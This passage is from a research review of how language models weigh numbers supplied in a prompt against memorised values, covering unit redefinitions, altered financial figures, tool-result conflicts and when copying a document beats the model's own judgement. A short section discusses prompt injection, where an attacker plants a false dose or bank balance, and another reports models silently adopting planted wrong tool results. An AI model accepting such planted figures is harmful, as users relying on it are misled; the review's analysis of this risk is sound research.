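Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, which may be why frequency made no difference there. For minutes, the gap widened from 60 to 88 points as the number of examples rose from two to 16, so the examples helped most with common numbers.

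Razeghi and colleagues removed the multiplications the model was most likely to have memorised. Its accuracy on the rest still depended heavily on how often the numbers appeared in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised whole calculations.

These results show only that the model calculated less well with rarer numbers. They can't show override, because nothing in the prompts conflicted with what the model had learned; a minute, for example, always had 60 seconds. Frequency may not be the cause of the errors, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues state that they make no causal claim.

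Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested how the frequency of names in training data affects a model's answer when the prompt contradicts a memorised fact. They gave EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile, almost 63,000 prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. The more often a country's name occurred in the Pile, the more often the models gave its real capital. The models were also less likely to give the false capital if that city was common in the Pile. Perhaps a model that has often read about Beijing links the city so firmly to China that it rarely gives it as the capital of Poland.

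This is better evidence that repetition strengthens a memorised answer, though it is still a correlation. The link with a country's frequency also disappears in the two largest Qwen3 models, and Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so the newer models may know even rarely mentioned countries well. Alternatively, the general word counts the researchers used may not match Qwen3's training text, which is not public. If the first explanation is right, frequency may still matter for facts much more obscure than a country's capital, such as the dose of an uncommon drug.

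### Attention heads that favour one answer

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at that position. Each head and block adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

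Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head contributes to a particular answer. For the prompt about Poland, Yu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded what each head added to the total just before the model answered.
2. They converted that contribution into a score for "Warsaw" and a score for "London".
3. They subtracted one score from the other. If a head consistently favoured the real capital across many prompts, they called it a memory head. If it favoured the false one, they called it an in-context head.
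4. They multiplied the chosen head's output by a constant and had the model answer again.

Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads each, 384 in total. The most effective change was to multiply the output of one memory head, in layer 15, by −0.7. The negative sign made the head suppress the answers it had previously promoted. Over the full set of prompts, the share of supplied answers rose from 26% to 86%, while the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4% and the memorization ratio from 0.62 to 0.04.

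This result is stronger than a correlation because changing one part of the network changed the answers. The intervention also removed the effect of frequency, so the model adopted false capitals about equally often for common and rare countries.

Making the model rely more on its memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads may not be enough, because earlier research found that feed-forward blocks store many facts.

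The memory head's weights mainly promote geographical words, so it may help the model recall places rather than choose between memory and the prompt. Reversing it would then damage that recall and leave "London" as the strongest candidate. Consistent with this, when Yu and colleagues made the same change on a data set covering many kinds of facts, the model gave both supplied and memorised answers less often and gave more invalid answers.

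### Heads that switch roles

An attention head's effect can also depend on how the prompt presents the false claim. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Google's Gemma-2b one at a time. They asked the model about capitals, using prompts that contained either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting the false claim. The table shows how removing each of four influential heads changed the probability of the answer given in the prompt.

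| Head removed | One false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 points | +8 points |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 points | −13 points |

All four heads suppressed the supplied answer when the prompt contained one false sentence, but two of them supported it when the prompt contained a paragraph instead. The paper calls all four "context heads", although by the definition Yu and colleagues used, a head that suppresses the supplied answer would be a memory head.

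Changing too many heads at once can also weaken the effect. In prompts with a false paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the memorised answer a probability of 3%. Changing the most helpful head raised this to 12%, and changing the top three raised it to 24%, but changing the top ten raised it to only 14%. Each head works on what the earlier layers pass to it, so altering one head can change what later heads do.

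Li and colleagues designed a method to avoid this problem. It selects only heads that help with every type of prompt, runs the model once to record their outputs, and runs it again with scaled copies of those outputs added. The method could steer models back to memorised answers even when a paragraph supported the false answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies contradictions within a model's memory, found that the number of heads researchers need to change depends strongly on the method. None of these findings suggest that a single component controls whether a model uses its memory or the prompt.

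### Where the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the point in the network at which one answer becomes clearly more probable than the other. After each layer, they converted the running total into probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and compared the probabilities of the supplied and memorised capitals. They did this for all 31 models, with 500 prompts per condition. In every model family, the two probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

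The memory head in Pythia-1.4b fits this pattern, since layer 15 of 24 is in the second half. But a preference could arise earlier in a form that this conversion doesn't detect. Two of the four Gemma heads are in layers 8 and 9 of 26, and removing them changed the outcome. The result therefore shows where the preference becomes readable as a word, which may be well after the competition begins.

All these studies of heads and layers concern names, mostly of capital cities, which the model can either recall ("Warsaw") or copy from the prompt ("London"). The marathon question is different because neither 24,706 nor 14,824 appears in the prompt, and the model has to calculate whichever one it gives. None of these studies examines how a model calculates with a redefined unit, so it is still a guess that a memory head exists for the length of a minute.

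### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Models may make some errors with units because they never convert one unit to the other. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models belonged to the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

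The paper measures how close two quantities are with what it calls the quantity margin. If the quantities are r₁ of unit u₁ and r₂ of unit u₂, and s(u) is the size of a unit in some common base unit, then

quantity margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂).

A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger, and a negative margin means that the second is. With metres as the base unit and base-10 logarithms, the example works out as follows:

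- the numerals contribute log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96
- the units contribute log 0.01 − log 1 = −2
- the margin is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger

In a comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m, the much larger numeral favours the first quantity, while the much larger unit favours the second. The models did well when the margin was large, but their accuracy dropped sharply in cases like this one, where the two cues almost cancel out.

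A model that converted both lengths to centimetres would only have to compare 110 with 120. Sasaki and colleagues tested whether the models did something like this by trying to predict their preferences from different kinds of information. They measured each preference as the difference between the average log-probabilities the model gave the two answers. The table shows how well each kind of information predicted Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences for metric lengths. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

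| Information used for the prediction | R², all examples | R², margin between −0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between the numerals and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Rough sizes of those two differences | 0.836 | 0.749 |

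In close comparisons, two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, predict most of the model's preference. The margin between the quantities, which determines the right answer, predicts almost none of it. In both "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "110 cm or 1 m", the first numeral is larger and the second unit is larger, but the right answers are 1.2 m and 110 cm. A model that used only these cues would answer both questions the same way and get one wrong.

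The prediction method may explain part of the contrast in the table. A model that converted exactly would switch abruptly from one answer to the other at a margin of zero, and a linear formula fits an abrupt switch badly. Sasaki and colleagues report that methods that can fit curves also supported their main findings. The drop in accuracy near zero is separate evidence against exact conversion.

They also replaced part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another comparison and checked whether the answer changed as expected. This worked best for the parts that tracked the numeral and unit differences. Replacing the parts that tracked the two quantities on a common scale also worked more often than chance, so the models seem to represent converted sizes to some extent. All these tests used short answers and no reasoning models. A model that writes "1.2 m = 120 cm" before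 answering may avoid the problem.

#### How a cue can look like an override

Suppose a prompt redefines a metre as 90 cm and asks whether 100 cm or 1.05 m is longer. Under the new definition, 1.05 m is 94.5 cm, so 100 cm is longer. Under the usual definition, 1.05 m is 105 cm, so it is longer. A model that relied on metres being larger than centimetres, which is still true under the new definition, would choose 1.05 m. A scorer would record an override, even though the model had not used the memorised value of 100 cm per metre.

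### Unused numbers and unrelated ones

Models also fail to use numbers they have memorised. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models to compare quantities such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately asked for each value. A model's direct comparisons were right less often than comparisons based on the values it gave.

Three other cues helped explain the choices: which name came first, which was better known, and which had stronger associations with words such as "longest". The order of the names mattered most. The smallest Qwen3 model was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Reasoning before answering raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still often contradicted the values they had given. In many of the reasoning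 traces Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to have chosen an answer before it produced any numbers.

A model that ignores a number given in the prompt may be relying on some other cue rather than on a number it has memorised.

Unrelated numbers in the prompt can also affect an answer. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, asked four models for figures such as a place's population after showing them solved examples about other places. The models' answers tended to shift towards the average of the example answers, even after the researchers controlled for the true value. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in smaller models.

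Takagi and colleagues found the same shift in the part of the network's internal state that tracks size, before the model began its answer. A document full of prices could therefore lead the model to give a number that is neither the relevant price nor a memorised one. Three-way scoring would usually count that number as "other".

### Unusual units and skipped conversions

A model may give a quantity accurately in one unit but not in another. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for food prices, distances between cities and income per person in various units and currencies. They scored each model as 100 minus its average percentage error, capping each error at 100%.

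Models usually did best in the customary unit for the place or type of data. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound. The customary unit gave the best score in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and data set.

To answer in another unit, a model has to recall the figure in the usual unit, recall the conversion factor and do the arithmetic. The scores don't show which step failed. A price per kilogram is about 2.2 times the price per pound, so a model asked for the price per pound would score zero if it recalled the right price per kilogram but didn't convert it. It could also score zero if it used a badly wrong conversion factor.

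The largest models recovered most of the lost accuracy when told to explain their steps first. Their average score for other currencies was 72% lower than for US dollars without the steps, and about the same with them. The smaller models improved but remained well behind. Writing out the steps raised the cost of an answer by between 185% and 302%. For currencies, the steps started from US dollars 91% of the time.

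That habit shows how closely a memorised figure can be tied to its usual unit, but it isn't an override because the prompts contained no competing figure.

Even when the prompt supplies a conversion factor, the model may not apply it properly. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested unit conversions on seven models of the time. When the prompt included four worked examples, ChatGPT got 79.7% right in English and 72.7% in Chinese. Adding the necessary conversion facts changed these scores to 76.0% and 73.7%. Since those facts were true, the test resembles the control that supplies the true value, and roughly a quarter of the answers were wrong even though the prompt didn't conflict with the true values. Xu and colleagues found that most errors came from misjudging the scale between units, such as the factor of ten between decimetres and centimetres.

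Most of the more recent systems tested in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) handle ordinary conversions far better. The study restated quantities in smaller units, for example changing 2 m to 200 cm, but still asked for the answer in the original unit. Four of the five systems lost at most 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98.0% to 69.9%. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 differed from the right one by an exact power of ten, as they would if the model had skipped a conversion or misplaced a decimal point. Mistral Small 4 ran with reasoning switched off, and its errors were concentrated in two types of question.

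Models can also accept a wrong conversion instead of overriding it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted faulty unit conversions into a model's written working. GPT-4o-mini carried one such error through to its final answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected.

### Which conversion errors come from memory

An exact figure can reveal how a model converted units, as in the marathon question with the 100-second minute, where the run takes 247.06 minutes:

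| Answer in seconds | Calculation that produces it | Does it point to the memorised 60? |
|---|---|---|
| 14,824 | 247.06 × 60 | Yes |
| 4.12 | 247.06 ÷ 60 | Yes, with the conversion also done backwards |
| 247 | No conversion | No |
| 2.47 | 247.06 ÷ 100 | No, the model used the supplied value backwards |
| 2,471 | 247.06 × 10 | No, the likeliest cause is a lost zero |

Three-way scoring counts 4.12 as "other", although that answer also depends on the memorised 60, so overrides may be slightly more common than the anchoring rate indicates. The invented-unit control can show whether memory affects the last three answers.

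Comparison questions are much less informative, because a model can give the answer that fits the usual definition by using the memorised factor, relying on a cue about the units or guessing. A wrong comparison therefore shows that the model failed to apply the supplied definition correctly, but not that it used a memorised value instead.

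## Tests on financial filings, tool outputs and monitoring data

Researchers have tested models with numbers from company accounts, other programs and instruments, which people often give models at work. In many of these tests, however, the supplied number conflicts with other text in the prompt or with the model's own calculation, so if the model doesn't use the number, a memorised value is not the cause.

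### Altered figures from company accounts

American companies' annual reports are public, so a model may be able to answer questions about them from memory. Du and Tang (2025) checked for this in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* by changing the figures. They tested six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8.

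The researchers asked for total assets, net income or one of three ratios, such as the current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities). Suppose a report lists current assets of $300 million and current liabilities of $200 million, a ratio of 1.5. If the researchers change the current assets to $360 million, the right answer becomes 1.8, and a model that still answers 1.5 is probably relying on memory.

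Each model received the altered figures in a short packet of evidence, either as plain text or in XBRL, a format that labels every figure with its meaning, unit and period. Other versions also contained the original values as decoys, either presented as figures for an earlier period or one part of the company, or given in the wrong unit. Du and Tang changed the figures for 100 questions but dropped one whose new ratio of liabilities to assets exceeded 6,000% and for which the services hosting the models repeatedly returned no answer. That left 99 questions and 2,970 responses.

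The models answered 99.7% of the questions correctly from the altered figures, and 99.5% when the packet also contained the decoys. The rates were the same for plain text and XBRL. Each condition had 594 responses, so these rates correspond to two errors without decoys and three with them. A response also counted as wrong if it had the wrong unit or didn't cite evidence for every figure it needed, so these errors may not be overrides.

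#### What the test leaves out

The test doesn't show that the models had memorised the original figures. Without evidence, they declined to answer any of the questions, so their closed-book answers are unknown. The sample also drew equally from four company size groups, and models are unlikely to have memorised the accounts of many small companies. Where a model had no memorised figure, the test is like the control with an invented unit and can't show whether the model would use the supplied number instead of a memorised one.

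The decoys don't fill this gap, because an original value labelled with an earlier year is itself supplied in the packet, and a model can reject it by reading the label. The paper also doesn't report accuracy by the size of the change, which mattered a great deal for the drug doses and other figures in ClashEval.

The packets were much simpler than a filing. In the main experiment, which used unaltered figures, a packet with only the necessary facts averaged 14 words. In a complete annual report, an altered figure would conflict with others. If total assets were changed, for example, they would no longer equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, and a model could work out the original value from the rest of the accounts. Du and Tang state that their packets are not consistent financial statements.

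The main experiment shows how much the packets helped. On 432 questions about real figures, the six models averaged 99.5% when they received just the necessary facts as text. When a keyword search chose about 1,700 words from the filing instead, accuracy fell to 47.2%. The failures had several causes:

- In 17.6% of cases, the search didn't return all the figures needed.
- In 22.5%, the model had the figures but declined to answer.
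- In 10.2%, it had them but gave a wrong value.
- In 2.4%, it gave the right value but didn't cite all the evidence.

When Du and Tang padded the 14-word packets to about 1,700 words with other facts from the same filing, accuracy was 99.8%, so the length of the text didn't cause the errors. The models had trouble locating figures in extracts from the filing and working out which row and column of a table they belonged to. For users of such a system, a poor search is a much larger risk than any reliance on memory that this test detected.

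### Retrieving a number and using it

Du and Tang ask for a figure or a simple ratio, so the answer shows whether the model used the evidence. If an investor instead asks whether to sell a company's shares, a recommendation to sell doesn't show which figures influenced it, even if the model can quote them all.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, measured this influence directly. For each of 12 American companies, they added a paragraph to a condensed version of the company's annual report. The paragraph described a risk and gave exact amounts, for example for a legal settlement or a loan agreement limit that the company was close to breaching. They then added unrelated accounting and legal text until the prompt was 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long, keeping the information about the company the same at every length.

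They calculated the paragraph's influence as

influence = judgement with the risk paragraph − average judgement with five neutral paragraphs in its place.

For openly available models, the judgement was the probability of recommending a sale rather than a purchase. If that probability is 40% with the risk paragraph and averages 36.8% with the neutral ones, the influence is 3.2 percentage points. For Alibaba's commercial model Qwen3.8-max, which doesn't provide such probabilities, the judgement was the probability it stated that the company would default within a year. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked for the filing's information about the risk and checked the amounts in the reply.

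| Length of prompt | Qwen3.5-9B-Base: influence on sale probability | Qwen3.5-9B-Base: companies whose risk it could retrieve | Qwen3.8-max: influence on default probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3.2 points | 12 of 12 | 6.06 points |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.5 points | 12 of 12 | 3.79 points |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.1 points | 12 of 12 | 4.59 points |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.4 points | 12 of 12 | 3.15 points |

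Any inserted paragraph can shift a model's judgement slightly, so Liu and Liu also inserted irrelevant ones for comparison. At 32,000 tokens and above, the risk paragraph affected Qwen3.5-9B-Base's judgement no more than an irrelevant paragraph did, even though the model could still report the amounts for all 12 companies.

The result is less clear for stronger models. Qwen3.8-max's response fell by about half and, at 128,000 tokens, was no longer clearly different from its response to irrelevant paragraphs. But the test covered only 12 companies, so chance could explain the fall. The response of a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters fell from 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens to 3.4 points at 128,000.

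#### The size of the risk

Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. In 2,000-token prompts, Qwen3.5-9B-Base's sale probability was 23 points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. At 128,000 tokens, the gap was only 4 points. The model still put 79% of pairs in the right order, down from 93%, but the severity of the risk hardly affected its recommendation. Qwen3.8-max did much better, keeping 88% of its original gap.

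#### How far the result goes

Unlike the question about selling, the retrieval question names the risk, so the model knows what to look for. High retrieval scores therefore show that a model could find the amounts when asked, but not that it considered them when making its recommendation. There is also no correct answer for how much a settlement should change a recommendation, but unrelated text is no reason for the settlement's effect to disappear.

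People would also not normally use Qwen3.5-9B-Base, since it lacks post-training. The post-trained version behaved erratically. At 8,000 tokens and above, the risk paragraph made it 3.0 to 5.1 points less likely to recommend a sale when the unrelated text came before the filing, but 0.9 to 1.9 points more likely when it came after. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this.

A smaller test used real disclosures from 20 companies. Removing a disclosure from an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens changed the most capable open model's sale probability by 3.7 points on average, but this could be due to chance. For the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news, the average change was 4.2 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Removing the same disclosures from the complete filings had no effect on the probability on average, even though the model retrieved all 20 correctly. This comparison is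 more realistic than the main one but harder to interpret, because a complete filing contains other information about the company that may justify giving one paragraph less weight.

#### Restating the facts before the decision

Liu and Liu tried several ways to restore the lost influence. The most effective was to have Qwen3.5-9B-Base first answer the question about the risk, then make its recommendation with both that answer and the filing in the prompt. With this procedure, the paragraph kept 67% of its influence when the length increased from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, compared with 12% without the procedure. A summary of the same facts written by the researchers worked about as well.

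This procedure may also make a model give the risk too much weight. At 2,000 tokens, it raised the risk's influence from 3.2 to 12.6 points. At 128,000 tokens, the influence with the procedure was 8.5 points, more than twice the unaided figure at 2,000 tokens. The results can't show which of these responses is the best judgement.

Other methods failed. Repeating the original paragraph just before the question had little effect, and longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3.8-max at 128,000 tokens. When Qwen3.5-9B-Base summarised the filing in sections and decided from its notes, the paragraph no longer influenced the decision at any length. The notes left out the risk in all 24 cases at 2,000 tokens and in 21 of 24 at 128,000. If a user asks for a general summary first, the figure may therefore be missing when the model decides.

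Experiments on the model's internal state suggest that it reads the information but loses it before making a judgement. Qwen3.5-9B-Base carries earlier text forward partly through attention and partly in a fixed-size running summary. When Liu and Liu replaced this summary with one from the neutral version of a filing, about two-thirds of the paragraph's influence disappeared, even though the model could still attend to the paragraph. Blocking attention to the paragraph removed a little under half of its influence. Neither experiment involved a competing memorised figure, so the failure to use the amounts isn't an override.

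### Tool results and the model's own answers

Many systems let a model call a calculator, a database or another program, which puts its result into the prompt. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied what happens when such a result differs from the model's own answer. They gave seven models questions from five standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model answered each question once from memory alone and once using only tools. If the two answers differed, the researchers counted a conflict and asked the model to resolve it.

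They report two rates modelled on ClashEval's. Tool bias is the error rate when only the model's memory was right, and memory bias is the error rate when only the tool was right. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the sum of the two biases.

| Model | Conflict | No conflict | Tool bias | Memory bias | Sum of biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 83.6 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 83.6 |
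| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 80.5 | 39.2 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 84.5 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 73.1 | 35.8 | 37.3 | 73.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 24.6 | 0.1 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 16.8 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

For six of the seven models, the two biases add up exactly to the share of questions with no conflict, and for the seventh they come within 0.2 points. Rates calculated from two separate groups of conflicts would add up to that share only by coincidence. The published biases seem to divide the questions on which memory and tool agreed, so they can't show how often the models followed each source when the two conflicted. The paper's average conflict rate of 49.8% is also wrong, since the seven rates in its table average 39.9%.

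GPT-4o's tool-based and memory-based answers conflicted on 14.1% of all questions. The tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, the memory-based answer on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. For Groq-Llama-3 8B, a small model trained to use tools, only the tool-based answer was right on 1.2% of questions, and only the memory-based answer on 38.1%. A model can call the wrong tool or give it the wrong input, so a tool's result isn't always more reliable than the model's memory.

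Conflicts were most common in mathematics, with rates often above 70% or 80% for arithmetic and algorithmic tasks. But "memory" there means the model's own calculation rather than a memorised constant. One example asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half as much white, and a model answering without a tool has to calculate the total of three. The paper doesn't break down the biases by subject, so it doesn't show whether models favour the tool's result or their own on numerical tasks.

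#### Planted tool results

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by controlling what the tool returns. Its 542 questions ask for facts such as names, places, dates and years. Each model first gives a closed-book answer, guessing if necessary, and then sees either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one as the result of a tool call. The table gives percentages for four small post-trained models and one larger model.

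| Model | Kept its correct answer when the tool was wrong | Followed the correct tool when its own answer was wrong | Repeated the tool's answer when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 96 | 85 |

These models usually used the tool's result, whether or not it was right. They rarely overrode a correct result, but they also gave up most of their own correct answers when the tool was wrong. Human readers checked 120 responses to a wrong tool result and found none that mentioned the disagreement between the tool's result and the model's own answer, so a user would have had no warning.

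Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed a value less often when it appeared in a retrieved passage instead of a tool result. The rate fell by 35 points for Qwen and 11 points for Llama when the value was wrong, and by 25 and 12 points when it was correct. Rewording the instructions changed how often a model kept its correct answer by 7 to 15 points, enough to change the ranking of the small models.

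Warnings had a similar drawback. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that the tool might be unreliable raised its rate of keeping its own correct answers by 13 points but lowered its rate of following correct tool results by 7. None of the questions required a calculation, so these figures may not apply when a model has to calculate an invoice using an exchange rate from a tool.

Larger models may rely on tools even more. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, let Qwen2.5 models consult a separate prediction program while sorting items in a network into categories. The models' answers agreed with the program's 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 98% at 7 billion. This shows that the larger model added almost no judgement of its own, though not that it was wrong to follow the program.

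### Readings that contradict a summary or forecast

A model can also ignore a supplied number because of something else in the prompt. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tests this with invented readings of a risk between 0 and 1, taken a minute apart. The model must predict whether the next reading will be above or below 0.5. No model could have memorised these readings, so a model that ignores them is following other evidence in the prompt, not its memory.

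In the simplest version, the readings point one way and a summary in words points the other. The readings might stay near 0.15, for example, while the summary describes a high and rising risk. Carletti and colleagues tested seven small open models, which chose between two answers without writing out any reasoning. With only the correct source in the prompt, all of them were highly accurate. With both sources, they showed different preferences:

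- The Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, favoured the readings.
- Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B leaned towards the summary. They were also slightly less accurate with readings alone, so they may have had more trouble interpreting them.
- Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced.

In this version, each source is correct equally often, and nothing in the prompt indicates which one is right. The results therefore show which source the models tend to follow, not how well they assess evidence. Changing whether the prompt described the risk to a patient, a machine or a financial asset shifted accuracy by only 3 to 7 points for most of the models, and by 13 to 14 points for the smallest.

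Nearly all the models favoured whichever source came later in the prompt, and the effect was larger for the summary than for the readings. The effect of order may depend on the task, since *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a bias towards earlier evidence when several supplied documents disagreed.

Carletti and colleagues then gave the models a reason to prefer one source over the other. When the two sources covered different periods, the models usually followed the more recent one, as they should. They were worse at taking reliability into account. When half the readings were missing, or the summary came with a note that its data was partly corrupted, the models still followed the unreliable source fairly often.

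The models failed most when the prompt included a forecast from an external tool. The prompt states that the tool has analysed the same observations, but its forecast always falls on the wrong side of 0.5. In one example, a summary describes a high risk and the tool predicts 0.27 for the next minute. When the observations came before the forecast, the Qwen3 models and Gemma often scored close to zero, which means they followed the forecast almost every time. Putting the observations after the forecast improved accuracy substantially. Llama and Mistral were much less affected.

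The readings change little from one minute to the next, so a series that ends near 0.9 is strong evidence against a forecast of 0.27. Some of the models still gave the forecast more weight than the whole series. Following a forecast isn't unreasonable in itself, since a user with an accurate tool would want the model to do so. The scores are close to zero partly because the forecast in this test is never right.

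## When a model should use the supplied number, and what makes it do so

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a supplied number conflicts with a memorised one. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, argue that the answer should come from the passage in the prompt, which may report recent events or something only the user knows. Wu and colleagues argue in *ClashEval* that the model should judge which source is right. A third position is that the model should point out the conflict and let the user decide. The best choice depends on the kind of number supplied.

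### A stipulation, a document and a typing error

When the prompt stipulates a unit, such as the 100-second minute, the model should clearly use the supplied number because there is no factual claim to evaluate. Mentioning that a minute normally has 60 seconds does no harm, but stopping to ask whether the user means it delays the answer unnecessarily.

It is harder to say when a model should rely on a retrieved document. In May 2024 Google's search engine displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* recounts that both answers repeated web pages, one a joke and the other satire. A model that had weighed those pages against its own knowledge could have left them out.

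The argument for following the document anyway is that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a figure is still true. Confidence partly reflects how often the figure appeared in the training text. A tax rate that stood for 20 years will appear often, even if parliament changed it last month. So a model may be most confident about the figures that a new document is meant to correct.

A model can avoid choosing between the supplied figure and the memorised one by giving both, which adds only a sentence, but models are not very good at this. Sun and colleagues gave models two passages that contradicted each other and expected an answer covering both. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd.

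Pointing out the conflict is most clearly justified when the number looks like a typing error. Suppose a user writes that a hectare is 1,000 square metres and asks how many hectares there are in a field of 50,000 square metres. A hectare is 10,000 square metres, so the user may have dropped a zero. Answering 50 follows the prompt but is probably useless, while answering 5 without comment replaces a figure the user may have meant. Such "input distrust" made reasoning models solve the wrong puzzle. A better reply gives 50 and adds that the answer would be 5 with the standard hectare.

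Asking before answering makes sense when a mistake would do serious harm. *Don't Pick a Winner* scores a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. Under that scoring, a model should answer only if its best answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer scored −9 instead, as might suit a question about a drug dose, the threshold would rise to 90%.

#### Whether accepting redefinitions makes a model easier to mislead

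Sun and colleagues warn that making models follow their context blindly could increase the risk of prompt injection. A model that accepts any redefinition might also accept a false dose or bank balance planted by an attacker.

This worry is reasonable, but it treats following a user's instructions and believing any text in the prompt as the same thing. Users are entitled to redefine anything for their own calculations, but that doesn't extend to text from a web page returned by a search. Both arrive in the same prompt, so the model has to keep track of who supplied which number. There is some evidence that models can follow instructions without being gullible. In tests by Jeripity Venkata, GPT-5.5 nearly always followed or ignored a false statement as instructed, though an attacker can write instructions too.

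### How often the document has to be right

*ClashEval*'s figures allow a rough estimate of when a model would do better by simply copying its documents. Let q be the share of conflicts in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. In the remaining conflicts, the memory is right and the document is wrong. GPT-4o answered correctly in 90.3% of the first kind and 32.7% of the second, so the two strategies score:

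- GPT-4o's own judgement: 0.903q + 0.327(1 − q)
- always following the document: q

The scores are equal when q = 0.327 / (1 − 0.903 + 0.327) ≈ 0.77. Above that, copying scores higher. Claude Opus's rates were 90.1% and 58.5%. It was better at rejecting false documents, so its threshold is higher, at about 0.86. The table gives the expected percentage of correct answers.

| Strategy | Document right in 50% of conflicts | In 80% | In 95% |
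|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own judgement | 61.5 | 78.8 | 87.4 |
| Claude Opus's own judgement | 74.3 | 83.8 | 88.5 |
| Always follow the document | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Always use memory | 50 | 20 | 5 |

These models are from 2024, and the calculation leaves out cases where both sources are right or both are wrong. It also assumes that copying never fails, but even with a correct document, GPT-4o gave an answer that matched neither source 5.6% of the time. If a copying rule made the same errors, the threshold would rise from 0.77 to 0.89 for GPT-4o and from 0.86 to 0.93 for Claude Opus.

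The value of q is also easy to misjudge, because it is the share of conflicts in which the document is right, not the share of all documents that are right. The more a model knows, the more likely it is that a conflict comes from an error in the document. Suppose 95% of a company's documents are correct and their errors are unrelated to what the model knows. GPT-4o answered 47% of *ClashEval*'s questions correctly from memory. At that level of knowledge, the document would be right in about 96% of conflicts, so copying it would be the better choice. A model that knew 90% of the answers would rarely disagree with a correct document, and q would be only 68%.

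*ClashEval* can't provide a realistic estimate of q, because Wu and colleagues deliberately filled it with altered documents. A stipulation needs no estimate, since q is 1 by definition.

### Amplifying the document's influence

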